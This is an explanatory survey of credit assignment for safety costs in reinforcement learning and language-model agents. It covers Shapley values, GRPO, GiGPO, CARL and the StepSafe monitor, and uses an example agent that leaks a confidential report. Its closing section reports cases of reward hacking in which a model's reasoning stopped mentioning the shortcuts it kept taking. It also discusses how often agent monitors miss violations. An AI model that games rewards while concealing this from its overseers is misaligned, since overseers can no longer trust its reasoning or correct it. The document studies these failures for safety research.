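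Hidden causes can also make old records misleading, as with the wipers in the snow. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a helpful treatment that looks harmful because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients they sense are severely ill. An agent that learns by choosing its own actions avoids this problem if nothing hidden influences its choices.

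### Separating blame from bad luck

Mesnard and colleagues found a way to use hindsight without building a full causal model. They describe a girl, Alice, who plays football badly but wins because an unfamiliar teammate, Megan, turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes. But by the end of the match everyone knows how good Megan is, and taking her skill into account would have made the win predictable, so Alice's play would get little credit for it.

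Their method, counterfactual credit assignment, replaces the usual advantage estimate with

Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ),

where Gₜ is the return that followed and Φₜ is a summary of what hindsight revealed. For a safety cost, the same formula gives blame. Suppose that on half of all drives an unseen oil spill makes a collision unavoidable, and on the other half the car crashes only if it brakes late. It brakes late half the time, so the average chance of a crash is 0.75.

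| What happened | Blame without hindsight | Blame when hindsight reveals the oil |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking, oil | 0.25 | 0 |
| Late braking, no oil | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Early braking, oil | 0.25 | 0 |
| Early braking, no oil | −0.75 | −0.5 |

Both columns give late braking an average blame of 0.25 and early braking −0.25, so they push training in the same direction. But hindsight removes blame for crashes that no braking could have prevented, which makes each estimate less noisy.

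The summary must not reveal what the agent did. If late braking leaves skid marks and the summary includes them, the prediction already accounts for the late braking, so the braking gets no blame. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes everything to chance. They prevent this by training a second network to guess the action from the summary and penalizing the summary whenever it makes the guess more accurate. They prove that if the summary is fully independent of the action, the updates are correct on average and the advantage estimates are no noisier than usual.

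The first test of the method was a simple task with random noise in the reward. As the noise grew, ordinary training got much worse, while the method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, the method did worse because some information about the action still leaked into the summary.

In a harder test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next and open a door in the last. The key earned nothing by itself, the door earned 1, and each apple earned either 1 or 10 at random. A standard algorithm needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. Counterfactual credit assignment solved the task quickly and consistently. When every apple earned 1, both methods solved the task perfectly, so the advantage came from filtering out the randomness in the apple rewards.

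When the method evaluates an action, it treats the agent's later actions as luck too. It therefore doesn't determine how to divide the blame for a crash between high speed and late braking.

### When two actions share the blame

The icy bend example has two versions. In the first, the car crashes only if the driver both goes too fast and brakes late. In the second, the ice is worse and either mistake alone causes a crash. The table shows what happens when a replay swaps these actions for safe ones and keeps everything else the same.

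| | Crash needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Replace speed only | No crash | Crash |
| Replace braking only | No crash | Crash |
| Replace both | No crash | No crash |
| Blame for each, replacing one at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

Replacing one action at a time assigns full blame to each mistake in the first version, for a total of 2 from a single crash, and assigns no blame to any action in the second version.

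The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, solves this by replacing the actions in every possible order and averaging the blame each action gets. When the crash needs both actions, the first replacement prevents it, so the action replaced first gets a blame of 1. When either action is enough, the crash disappears only after the second replacement, so the action replaced second gets the 1. Each action goes first in one of the two orders, so its average is one half in both versions. The shares always add up to the difference between the real outcome and the outcome with every action replaced.

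But equal shares don't show how many mistakes the agent had to correct to save the car, which a designer may want to know. Correcting either one would have been enough in the first version, but the second required correcting both.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of *actual causes* does distinguish a crash that needs both mistakes from one that either mistake would cause. It starts from the but-for test, which an action or set of actions passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. When the crash needs both mistakes, each passes alone. When either is enough, only the pair passes. Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. Each mistake gets 1 when both are needed and ½ when either is enough. These degrees don't have to add up to the harm, so using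 them as charges would distort a budget.

Halpern and Pearl also consider how the outcome came about. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's stone would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the simple test. Their account allows other facts to be held fixed during the test, including the fact that Billy's stone never hit. Only Suzy's throw then passes. The Shapley value of each throw is one half, because it depends only on whether the bottle breaks in each replay.

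Holding facts fixed can mislead when later actions depend on earlier ones. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only after seeing the antidote. The victim survives. If a replay removes the antidote but keeps the poison, the victim dies, so the antidote looks like the cause of survival. However, the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

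A study of accountability looked for problems with the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation in Goofspiel, a card game, with 12 actions per game. In most games, the definition treated at least two actions in a way that failed one of the study's requirements. Correcting such failures changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how responsibility was calculated. The study didn't train agents on the results.

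The computation needed to check every set of actions grows quickly with the number of actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to find actual causes.

### Shapley values as charges

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use Shapley values to train agents. Let Y be the discounted outcome of a recorded trajectory with T steps, and let Y_Z be the outcome of a replay that replaces the actions in a set Z. The effect of the replacement is

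f(Z) = Y − Y_Z,

and the credit for step t is

φₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)].

The sum covers every set Z of steps that doesn't contain t. The factorial term is the share of all orders in which exactly the steps in Z come before t. If Y is a safety cost, a positive φₜ is the blame assigned to step t.

A *baseline policy* supplies the replacement actions. At the other steps, the agent repeats its recorded action if the replay is in the recorded state. If the state has changed, the agent picks a new action from its own policy, so an assassin who saw no antidote would not add poison. The environment likewise repeats its recorded response when the state and action match the recording, and otherwise draws a new one.

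This can change how the blame divides. Suppose high speed and late braking are each enough to cause a crash, the baseline is a careful driver, and the car's own policy brakes early whenever it is driving slowly. Replacing the speed alone now prevents the crash, because the car then brakes early too, so high speed gets all the blame.

The rule for the environment assumes that chance events are independent across different states and actions. Li and colleagues point out that the method can still handle any environment, since some model of this kind fits each one. But the assumption determines how the method assigns blame. At the traffic island, it means treating each side as freezing independently, even if the ice always covers the whole road.

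They set out four criteria for assigning credit:

- An action that didn't affect the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that did affect it gets some.
- An action gets more credit when the baseline is more likely to choose alternatives that show its effect.
- With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They offer a proof that φ-values meet all four, but the second can fail. Suppose a car turns left twice and hits a barrier. One turn each way would have been safe, but turning right twice leads to another barrier. If the baseline always turns right and the car's own policy always turns left, replacing either turn alone saves the car, but replacing both doesn't. Each turn's φ-value is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, although changing either one alone would have prevented the crash. The proof doesn't account for positive and negative effects canceling.

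An episode of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ sets of actions, too many to replay, so Li and colleagues draw sets at random and use each replay to update the estimates for all the steps at once. Each result counts positively towards the steps that replay replaced and negatively towards the others. They mostly draw sets that contain almost none or almost all of the steps, because those results carry the most weight. Their training algorithm, φ-PPO, uses the estimates in place of rewards and revisits old trajectories in which some action had a large effect.

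### Does the best policy stay the same?

Li and colleagues present a theorem that φ-values leave the best policy unchanged. As stated, the theorem can't be true for their training method, which uses the agent's current policy as the baseline. The credits in an episode add up to the real outcome minus the outcome with every action replaced. If the replacements come from the same policy, these two outcomes have the same average. The expected total credit is then zero for every policy, so it can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

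Learning can still work because policy-gradient methods compare actions, not totals. Li and colleagues argue that φ-values give the same average update as the original reward, but their proof leaves out the terms that link one step's credit to another step's action. A weaker result holds when the agent's own policy is the baseline. The average credit for an action is then its ordinary advantage multiplied by the average chance, over all the orders, that a replay still reaches the same state. This factor is always positive, so actions that are better than average still get positive credit and worse ones get negative credit.

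Suppose the car crashes only if it both speeds and brakes late, and it speeds in half of its drives. If the speed is replaced first, the car drives slowly in half of the replays, where braking late is harmless. Averaged over both orders of replacement, the blame for late braking is therefore three quarters of its ordinary advantage. This fraction can be much smaller for actions late in a long episode, because replacing earlier actions often leads to a different situation.

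The zero total matters more for safety than for ordinary rewards because a CMDP has a cost budget, and φ-values that average zero for every policy can't show whether the agent is within it. With a fixed careful driver as the baseline, the total is still only the agent's cost minus the careful driver's. A designer would have to use the original cost to check the budget and adjust the Lagrange multiplier, and use φ-values only to decide which actions to discourage.

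### Tests with luck and long delays

Li and colleagues compared φ-PPO with PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method), and eight credit-assignment methods, including RUDDER and counterfactual credit assignment. In the SkillLuck task, the first of 100 actions chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward almost immediately, and later actions don't affect it. The best policy chooses the skill branch and then the correct last action.

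Each method had 50 training runs of up to 3,000 episodes. Without added noise, several methods matched or beat φ-PPO. When every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did better than all of them, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. φ-PPO simulated each episode twice, the second time as a replay, but needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

The gap was clearest in a similar task where only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. In 1,000 runs of each method, φ-PPO succeeded every time, REINFORCE about 58% of the time, and PPO about 5%.

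The Combinatorial Lock tests delay instead of noise. An agent must choose correctly up to 25 times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and at every step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode for a little less than half the value. Each run started with one perfect trajectory in memory, so methods had to learn from a known success rather than find one. Over 20 runs at each length, φ-PPO was the only method that kept working beyond 10 steps, and all the others had collapsed by 15. φ-PPO needed both the φ-values and the replay of important trajectories, and it got worse on the longest locks, where random replacements nearly always break the sequence. With 16 replays per episode, it used fewer episodes than its competitors but no less simulation in total.

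These are small, artificial problems that suit the method. In SkillLuck, a replay with one irrelevant action changed returns immediately to the recorded states, so it reuses the recorded noise, which then cancels out. A robot or car with continuous positions would almost never return to exactly the same state. After one changed action, the replay would draw new noise for the rest of the episode, and much less of the noise would cancel.

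Replays also need a simulator that can restart from recorded states. In medicine, a learned model would have to replace the simulator, and it might be wrong about the treatments that doctors rarely tried.

### Blame compared with what?

φ-values depend on the baseline policy. Suppose a car crashes whenever it speeds, and it speeds in 90% of its drives. With its own policy as the baseline, a replay of a crash still has the car speeding 90% of the time, so the blame for speeding is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the car always speeds, the blame is zero. Compared with a driver who never speeds, it is 1.

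This is less of a problem for learning. When the car drives slowly, using its own policy as the baseline gives that choice a blame of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The difference between speeding and driving slowly is still 1, as it is with the careful baseline. Training can therefore correct a bad habit if the agent sometimes tries the alternative. But someone who read the blame as an explanation of the crash would conclude that speeding barely mattered.

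Li and colleagues show how the baseline affects credit in a small maze, where an agent takes 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline is random actions, nearly every step gets similar credit, because a mistake at any of them would probably have ruined the attempt. Their other baseline heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. It would have taken the right steps after the door, so those steps get almost no credit. Most of the credit goes to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that this baseline would have got wrong.

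A natural baseline for a safety rule would be a careful driver or a doctor who follows guidelines. But the designer then has to specify what counts as careful behaviour, which is some of the work that using counterfactuals was supposed to avoid.

### Tests on safety costs

Mesnard et al. and Li et al. tested their methods only on task rewards. Nobody seems to have used replays to divide a safety cost among the steps of one agent's trajectory and then trained the agent to keep that cost within a budget. The closest experiments use simpler counterfactuals or divide the blame among several agents.

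*TRACER* (2026) trains a language-model agent to choose how much of each software tool's output to keep. A learned model predicts the cost of the agent's choices and the cost if it had kept one tool's output in full. The difference is counted against that tool's setting. These are the costs of running the agent and don't measure safety. The method also changes only one tool's setting at a time. If two tools returned the same vital fact and the agent discarded both copies, restoring either would have helped, so each discard could get the full blame.

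*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses counterfactuals to infer a safety rule from an expert's behaviour. If the expert takes a long route when a shorter one would have earned more, the shorter route must break some rule. The method raises the average predicted cost along the whole rejected route, so it doesn't identify the step that breaks the rule.

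*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides a shared safety cost among cooperating agents, such as robots carrying a load that hits an obstacle. It calculates how much a tiny change in each agent's action would change the robustness score of the whole episode, and divides the cost at each step in proportion to those effects. It doesn't move cost from one step to another. It also ignores whether an action raises or lowers the score, so a robot that steers the load away from the obstacle can get as much blame as one that steers towards it.

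Even so, teams trained this way carried the load safely to its goal between 1.6 and 5.1 times as often as teams trained with other constrained methods. Zheng and colleagues use the divided costs to update the agents' policies and the original cost to adjust the Lagrange multiplier. A method that used φ-values would need to separate the two updates in the same way.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) is the most direct test of counterfactual blame on a safety cost. It trains groups of simulated cars to merge onto a motorway among human-driven ones. For each action a car could take, a learned model generates eight versions of the next five steps, and the average cost of the worst two is the action's risk. The car's responsibility at that step is how much the risk of its actual action exceeds the average risk under a safer reference policy, or zero if it doesn't. Training then requires cars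 with more responsibility to reduce risk by a larger amount.

The table compares this with a version that held all the cars equally responsible. Success means every car on the ramp merged without a collision.

| Traffic | Equal responsibility: crashes / successes | Counterfactual responsibility: crashes / successes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 7.0% / 59.3% | 2.0% / 88.0% |
| Medium | 5.3% / 49.7% | 2.7% / 50.7% |
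| Dense | 6.7% / 13.0% | 4.7% / 31.0% |

Each figure comes from 300 test episodes. In dense traffic, there were 14 crashes instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop in crashes in light traffic and the extra successes in light and dense traffic are too large to be easily explained by chance, although some doubt remains because each version had only three training runs. Cars with equal responsibility also drove much more slowly in dense traffic, at 13.9 metres per second instead of 22.0. This suggests that spreading blame evenly made the innocent cars too cautious.

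Teng and colleagues average each car's responsibility over the whole episode, so their experiment is stronger evidence that the method blames the right car than that it blames the right moment. Their model also predicts what might follow each action but does not reconstruct the chance events of the recorded drive. The safety cost already includes a warning when two vehicles are closing on each other, which makes it easier to assign than a single cost at the collision.

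The safer reference policy also depends on how the car usually drives. It multiplies the current probability of each action by e^(−risk) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a car speeds 90% of the time, and speeding has a risk of 1 while driving slowly has none, the reference policy still speeds 77% of the time. The car's responsibility for speeding is then 0.23, and it shrinks towards zero the more often the car speeds.

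## How is blame assigned within a language model's trajectory?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, and a single action can run to hundreds of words. A training method therefore has to assign blame to particular words as well as to steps. Counterfactual replay is harder for these agents because they may be working with live websites and files that can't be restored exactly to their earlier state. Most methods instead run the agent on the same task several times and compare the outcomes.

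### Turns, tool calls and tokens

An episode consists of *turns*. In each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a response. The response often starts with reasoning about what to do and ends with a reply to the user or a *tool call*, such as a command to open a file. The tool's output joins the conversation, and the next turn begins. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its policy gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

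*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. For agents, it divides the problem into identifying which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered. Simulated household and shopping tasks usually take 5 to 20 turns, but software tasks can take more than 100. In one set of software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Often the only feedback an agent gets is a single judgment of the whole task at the end.

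Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize a confidential sales report and email the summary to a colleague. The agent opens the report, checks the calendar, writes the summary and sends it to an outside address. The email leaks confidential information, and checking the calendar did not contribute to the leak.

### One verdict for every token

A common way to train such agents is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ. GRPO compares that reward with the others in the group:

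Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in attempt i then gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. GRPO doesn't use a critic, which saves memory and computation.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts and only the first leaks the report. If a leak earns −1 and anything else earns 0, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is √(3/16), or about 0.433. Each token in the first attempt gets −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73, and each token in the others gets 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ 0.58. The tokens for the outside address get −1.73, but so do the tokens with which the agent opened the report, checked the calendar and wrote a good summary.

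Some of these errors cancel. If all four attempts begin by opening the report, that action gets −1.73 once and 0.58 three times, for a total of zero. The error for the calendar check does not cancel within the group, because the check happened only in the attempt that leaked. As with the raw cost-to-go under terminal attribution, this error is noise that averages out over many groups.

The noise gets worse in longer episodes, though it is unclear by how much. Zhang estimates in one place that 100 turns make the signal for each action about 100 times worse, but writes elsewhere that no such general rule holds. The survey also describes an "echo trap", in which agents keep repeating the same tool call because training can't distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

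Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem for safety. If a leak earned −100 instead of −1, the advantages would still be −1.73 and 0.58. Raising the Lagrange multiplier therefore doesn't change the advantages when all the attempts do equally well at the task. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. A leak that earns −1 then gives advantages of −0.75 and 0.25, which grow in size with the penalty.

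GRPO also learns nothing about leaks from a group in which every attempt is safe. If the agent leaks in 1% of its attempts, about 96% of groups of four contain no leak. If it leaks in every attempt, GRPO again learns nothing about leaks, because no group contains a safe attempt for comparison.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a finer comparison. Their method, GiGPO, has five steps:

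1. The agent makes several attempts at a task from the same starting point, and GiGPO calculates an advantage for each whole attempt, as GRPO does.
2. GiGPO looks for states that occur more than once, such as the same web page.
3. For each of these states, it collects the actions the agent took there and the discounted return that followed each action.
4. It subtracts the average of these returns from each one, and may again divide by the standard deviation. The result is the action's step-level advantage.
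5. It adds the two advantages together.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts. In four it opens the confidential report, and in the other four it finds a public version. It sends two of the four confidential summaries to an outside address. The table gives the average advantage of each action, without discounting or dividing by the standard deviation.

| Action | Attempts | Whole-attempt advantage | Step-level advantage |
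|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the confidential report | 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Opens the public report | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sends the confidential summary outside | 2 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Sends the confidential summary to a colleague | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sends the public summary | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two columns match for the choice of report, because all eight attempts share the starting state, but they differ for the emails. The whole-attempt advantage rewards sending the public summary to any recipient, because those attempts happened to be safe. The step-level advantage is zero, because no attempt that reached that point could leak anything. A good cost critic would give the same result, but GiGPO gets it by averaging, without training a critic.

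Like a cost critic, GiGPO works only if the state records which report the agent opened. Zhang warns that two attempts can show the same text while something hidden differs, such as the contents of a database. It may then be impossible to tell from the record even whether an action helped or hurt.

Equivalent states can also look slightly different, and when GiGPO finds no repeated states, it reduces to GRPO. *SLEA-RL* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) therefore groups states by similarity, requiring a score of at least 0.85 in its tests. That could be risky for a safety rule, because two nearly identical screens may differ only in whether an address belongs to the company.

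Discounting creates another difficulty. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a shopping agent picks the wrong item, goes back, picks the right one and succeeds. The right choice gets more credit than the wrong one only because it came closer to the reward. Discounting also shrinks a penalty that comes later, so a detour that ends in the same leak scores better than the direct route.

Feng and colleagues trained two small language models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Each group had eight attempts. With the larger model, GiGPO completed 90.8% of the household tasks and GRPO 77.6%. In the store, the figures were 72.8% and 66.1%. These are averages over three training runs. Only 10 of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in detail reported repeated runs.

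The household tasks suited the method because more than 65% of the distinct states occurred more than once. Both tests measure task success and include no safety cost.

### Updating only where the choice matters

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, start from the observation that most actions hardly affect the outcome. They took 294 states from an agent that answers questions with a search engine. At each state, they had the agent choose its action again several times and, after each choice, finish the task without further randomness. At more than half of the states, the choice made almost no difference to the final reward. At about 10% of them, the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4, which for a yes-or-no reward means that between 20% and 80% of the choices led to success.

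Repeating this test throughout training would take a lot of compute, so CARL uses the agent's uncertainty as a stand-in. It samples several actions at a state and estimates their *entropy*, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. Decisive states tended to have higher entropy, but the reported effect size implies that a decisive state has higher entropy than an unimportant one only about 71% of the time.

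CARL builds a tree of attempts. It starts with a few complete attempts, then repeatedly returns to the state it has explored least relative to that state's entropy and tries another action there. A state's value is the average of the values that follow it, and an action's advantage is the value after the action minus the value before. CARL updates the policy only on actions that have an alternative in the tree.

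Suppose the tree branches once, when the summary is ready. One branch emails it outside and gets a reward of −1, and the other emails it to a colleague and gets 0. The value at the branch is −0.5, so the two emails get advantages of −0.5 and 0.5. Opening the report, checking the calendar and writing the summary have no alternatives in the tree, so training doesn't make them more or less likely.

By Zhang's criteria, a comparison from a restored state can support a causal claim, whereas entropy is only a proxy. CARL uses both, choosing where to branch by entropy and assigning credit by the branches' outcomes.

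With a model of 4 billion parameters and up to 32 actions per attempt, CARL updated the policy on 32 actions per question, 72% fewer than GRPO's 115. Its average score for correct answers was 59.2 out of 100, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. However, CARL generated more actions per question than GRPO, 141 compared with 115.

Accurate credit seems to have mattered more than the choice of states. In a version of the test with up to 10 actions per attempt, GRPO scored 57.0 and CARL 58.4. When CARL updated on every action, its score fell to 57.5. When it kept its selected states but gave each action the attempt's final reward, its score fell to 52.9, below GRPO's.

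All of these tests measure correct answers, and applying CARL to a safety rule would expose a weakness. An agent that has learned to send every summary to an outside address makes that choice with little uncertainty, so CARL would rarely try an alternative. The original measure of importance has the same weakness. If the agent picks the outside address 99% of the time, resampling the choice gives rewards with a standard deviation of only about 0.1, even though the choice completely determines whether the report leaks.

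### Learning when to intervene

In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) test credit assignment directly on safety, but they train a monitor instead of the agent. The monitor, StepSafe, is a language model that reads each action another agent proposes before the action runs, then lets the agent continue, asks for clarification or stops the action. Its mistakes also unfold over many steps, since it can miss the right moment to intervene or intervene too soon.

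For each unsafe trajectory in the training data, another language model marked three steps: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which an intervention could prevent the harm. StepSafe's score for a decision depends on when StepSafe makes that decision.

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of risk yet | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, rule not yet broken | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
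| The step that breaks the rule, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule broken, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the leak, the first sign of risk might be the agent looking up an outside address. Sending the email would then be both the breach and the last step at which harm could be prevented.

Training samples several decisions at the same point and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the average score of the others from its own score. Suppose that, when the agent looks up the address, one sampled decision is to ask (score 1), one is to stop (0.5) and two are to continue (−1 each). Asking gets an advantage of 1 − (0.5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1.5, stopping gets 0.83, and each decision to continue gets −1.17. These advantages don't change if the monitor then misses the email itself, whereas GRPO would penalize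 the whole run, including the correct decision to let the agent open the report.

Most steps in the data are harmless, so they could easily dominate training. Gu and colleagues therefore give half of the total weight to harmless steps and half to steps that call for intervention.

They compared this method with three alternatives, all starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The tests used 4,033 agent trajectories from five collections. A violation counts as missed if the monitor didn't intervene in time to prevent the harm. The combined score is the percentage of unsafe trajectories detected plus the percentage of safe ones left alone, minus 100.

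| Training method | Violations missed | Safe trajectories left alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one verdict per run | 31.5% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
| GRPO, one score per step | 34.8% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
| GiGPO | 38.3% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| StepSafe's comparison | 26.4% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

Assigning credit more finely did not automatically make the monitor safer. Both GiGPO and GRPO with a score for every step missed more violations than plain GRPO. Gu and colleagues attribute this to comparisons between decisions at different stages, and to returns that depend on later decisions. But GiGPO also raised fewer false alarms, so it missed more violations partly because its monitor was more permissive. StepSafe's comparison missed the fewest violations but raised the most false alarms, and its combined score was only 1.6 points higher than GRPO's.

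The full system also learns to explain its decisions. During training, a copy of the model is given the labels for dangerous steps and rules drawn from the monitor's own false alarms, and it guides the monitor's reasoning token by token. The monitor was tested on 327 pairs of trajectories, each containing a safe and an unsafe attempt at the same task. After learning to imitate labelled examples, it classified both attempts correctly in 70.9% of pairs. Adding the step-by-step scores lowered this to 68.2%, because the monitor flagged more of the safe attempts. Adding the guided reasoning raised it to 75.5%. This suggests that the scores made the monitor more likely to flag attempts, while the guided reasoning improved its ability to tell safe attempts from unsafe ones.

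The finished 4-billion-parameter monitor missed 27.6% of violations and did not flag 80.0% of safe trajectories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model without this training, did better, missing 18.0% of violations and correctly leaving 82.5% of safe trajectories unflagged.

These tests show how well StepSafe judges another agent, but not whether an agent trained on its judgments would behave more safely. False alarms could be a serious problem for such training. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs are unsafe, and each intervention by the smaller monitor adds a penalty of 1. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would correctly penalize about 36 of the 50 unsafe runs, but also about 190 of the 950 safe ones.

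### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

GRPO applies the same advantage to an agent's reasoning as to its actions. If the verdict depends only on the actions, sharing the advantage adds noise but doesn't favour one way of describing an action over another. Training can change the agent's written reasoning without improving its actions if the verdict also depends on that reasoning.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

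During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often its reasoning used those terms would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

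Under GRPO, a misplaced penalty can reinforce a shortcut, although Google may have used a different algorithm. Suppose two of four attempts take the same shortcut, and the penalty falls only on the one whose reasoning mentions it. That attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, while the other three, including the second one that took the shortcut, each get 0.58. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut along with the two honest attempts.

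In a comparable run, after the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the change, though it is only one comparison. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty can have a similar effect even if it is unrelated to shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving away from its original behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because a KL penalty usually applies to every token, and much of what such a model writes is reasoning. The model could avoid most of the penalty by reasoning much as it did before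 and changing only the solution.
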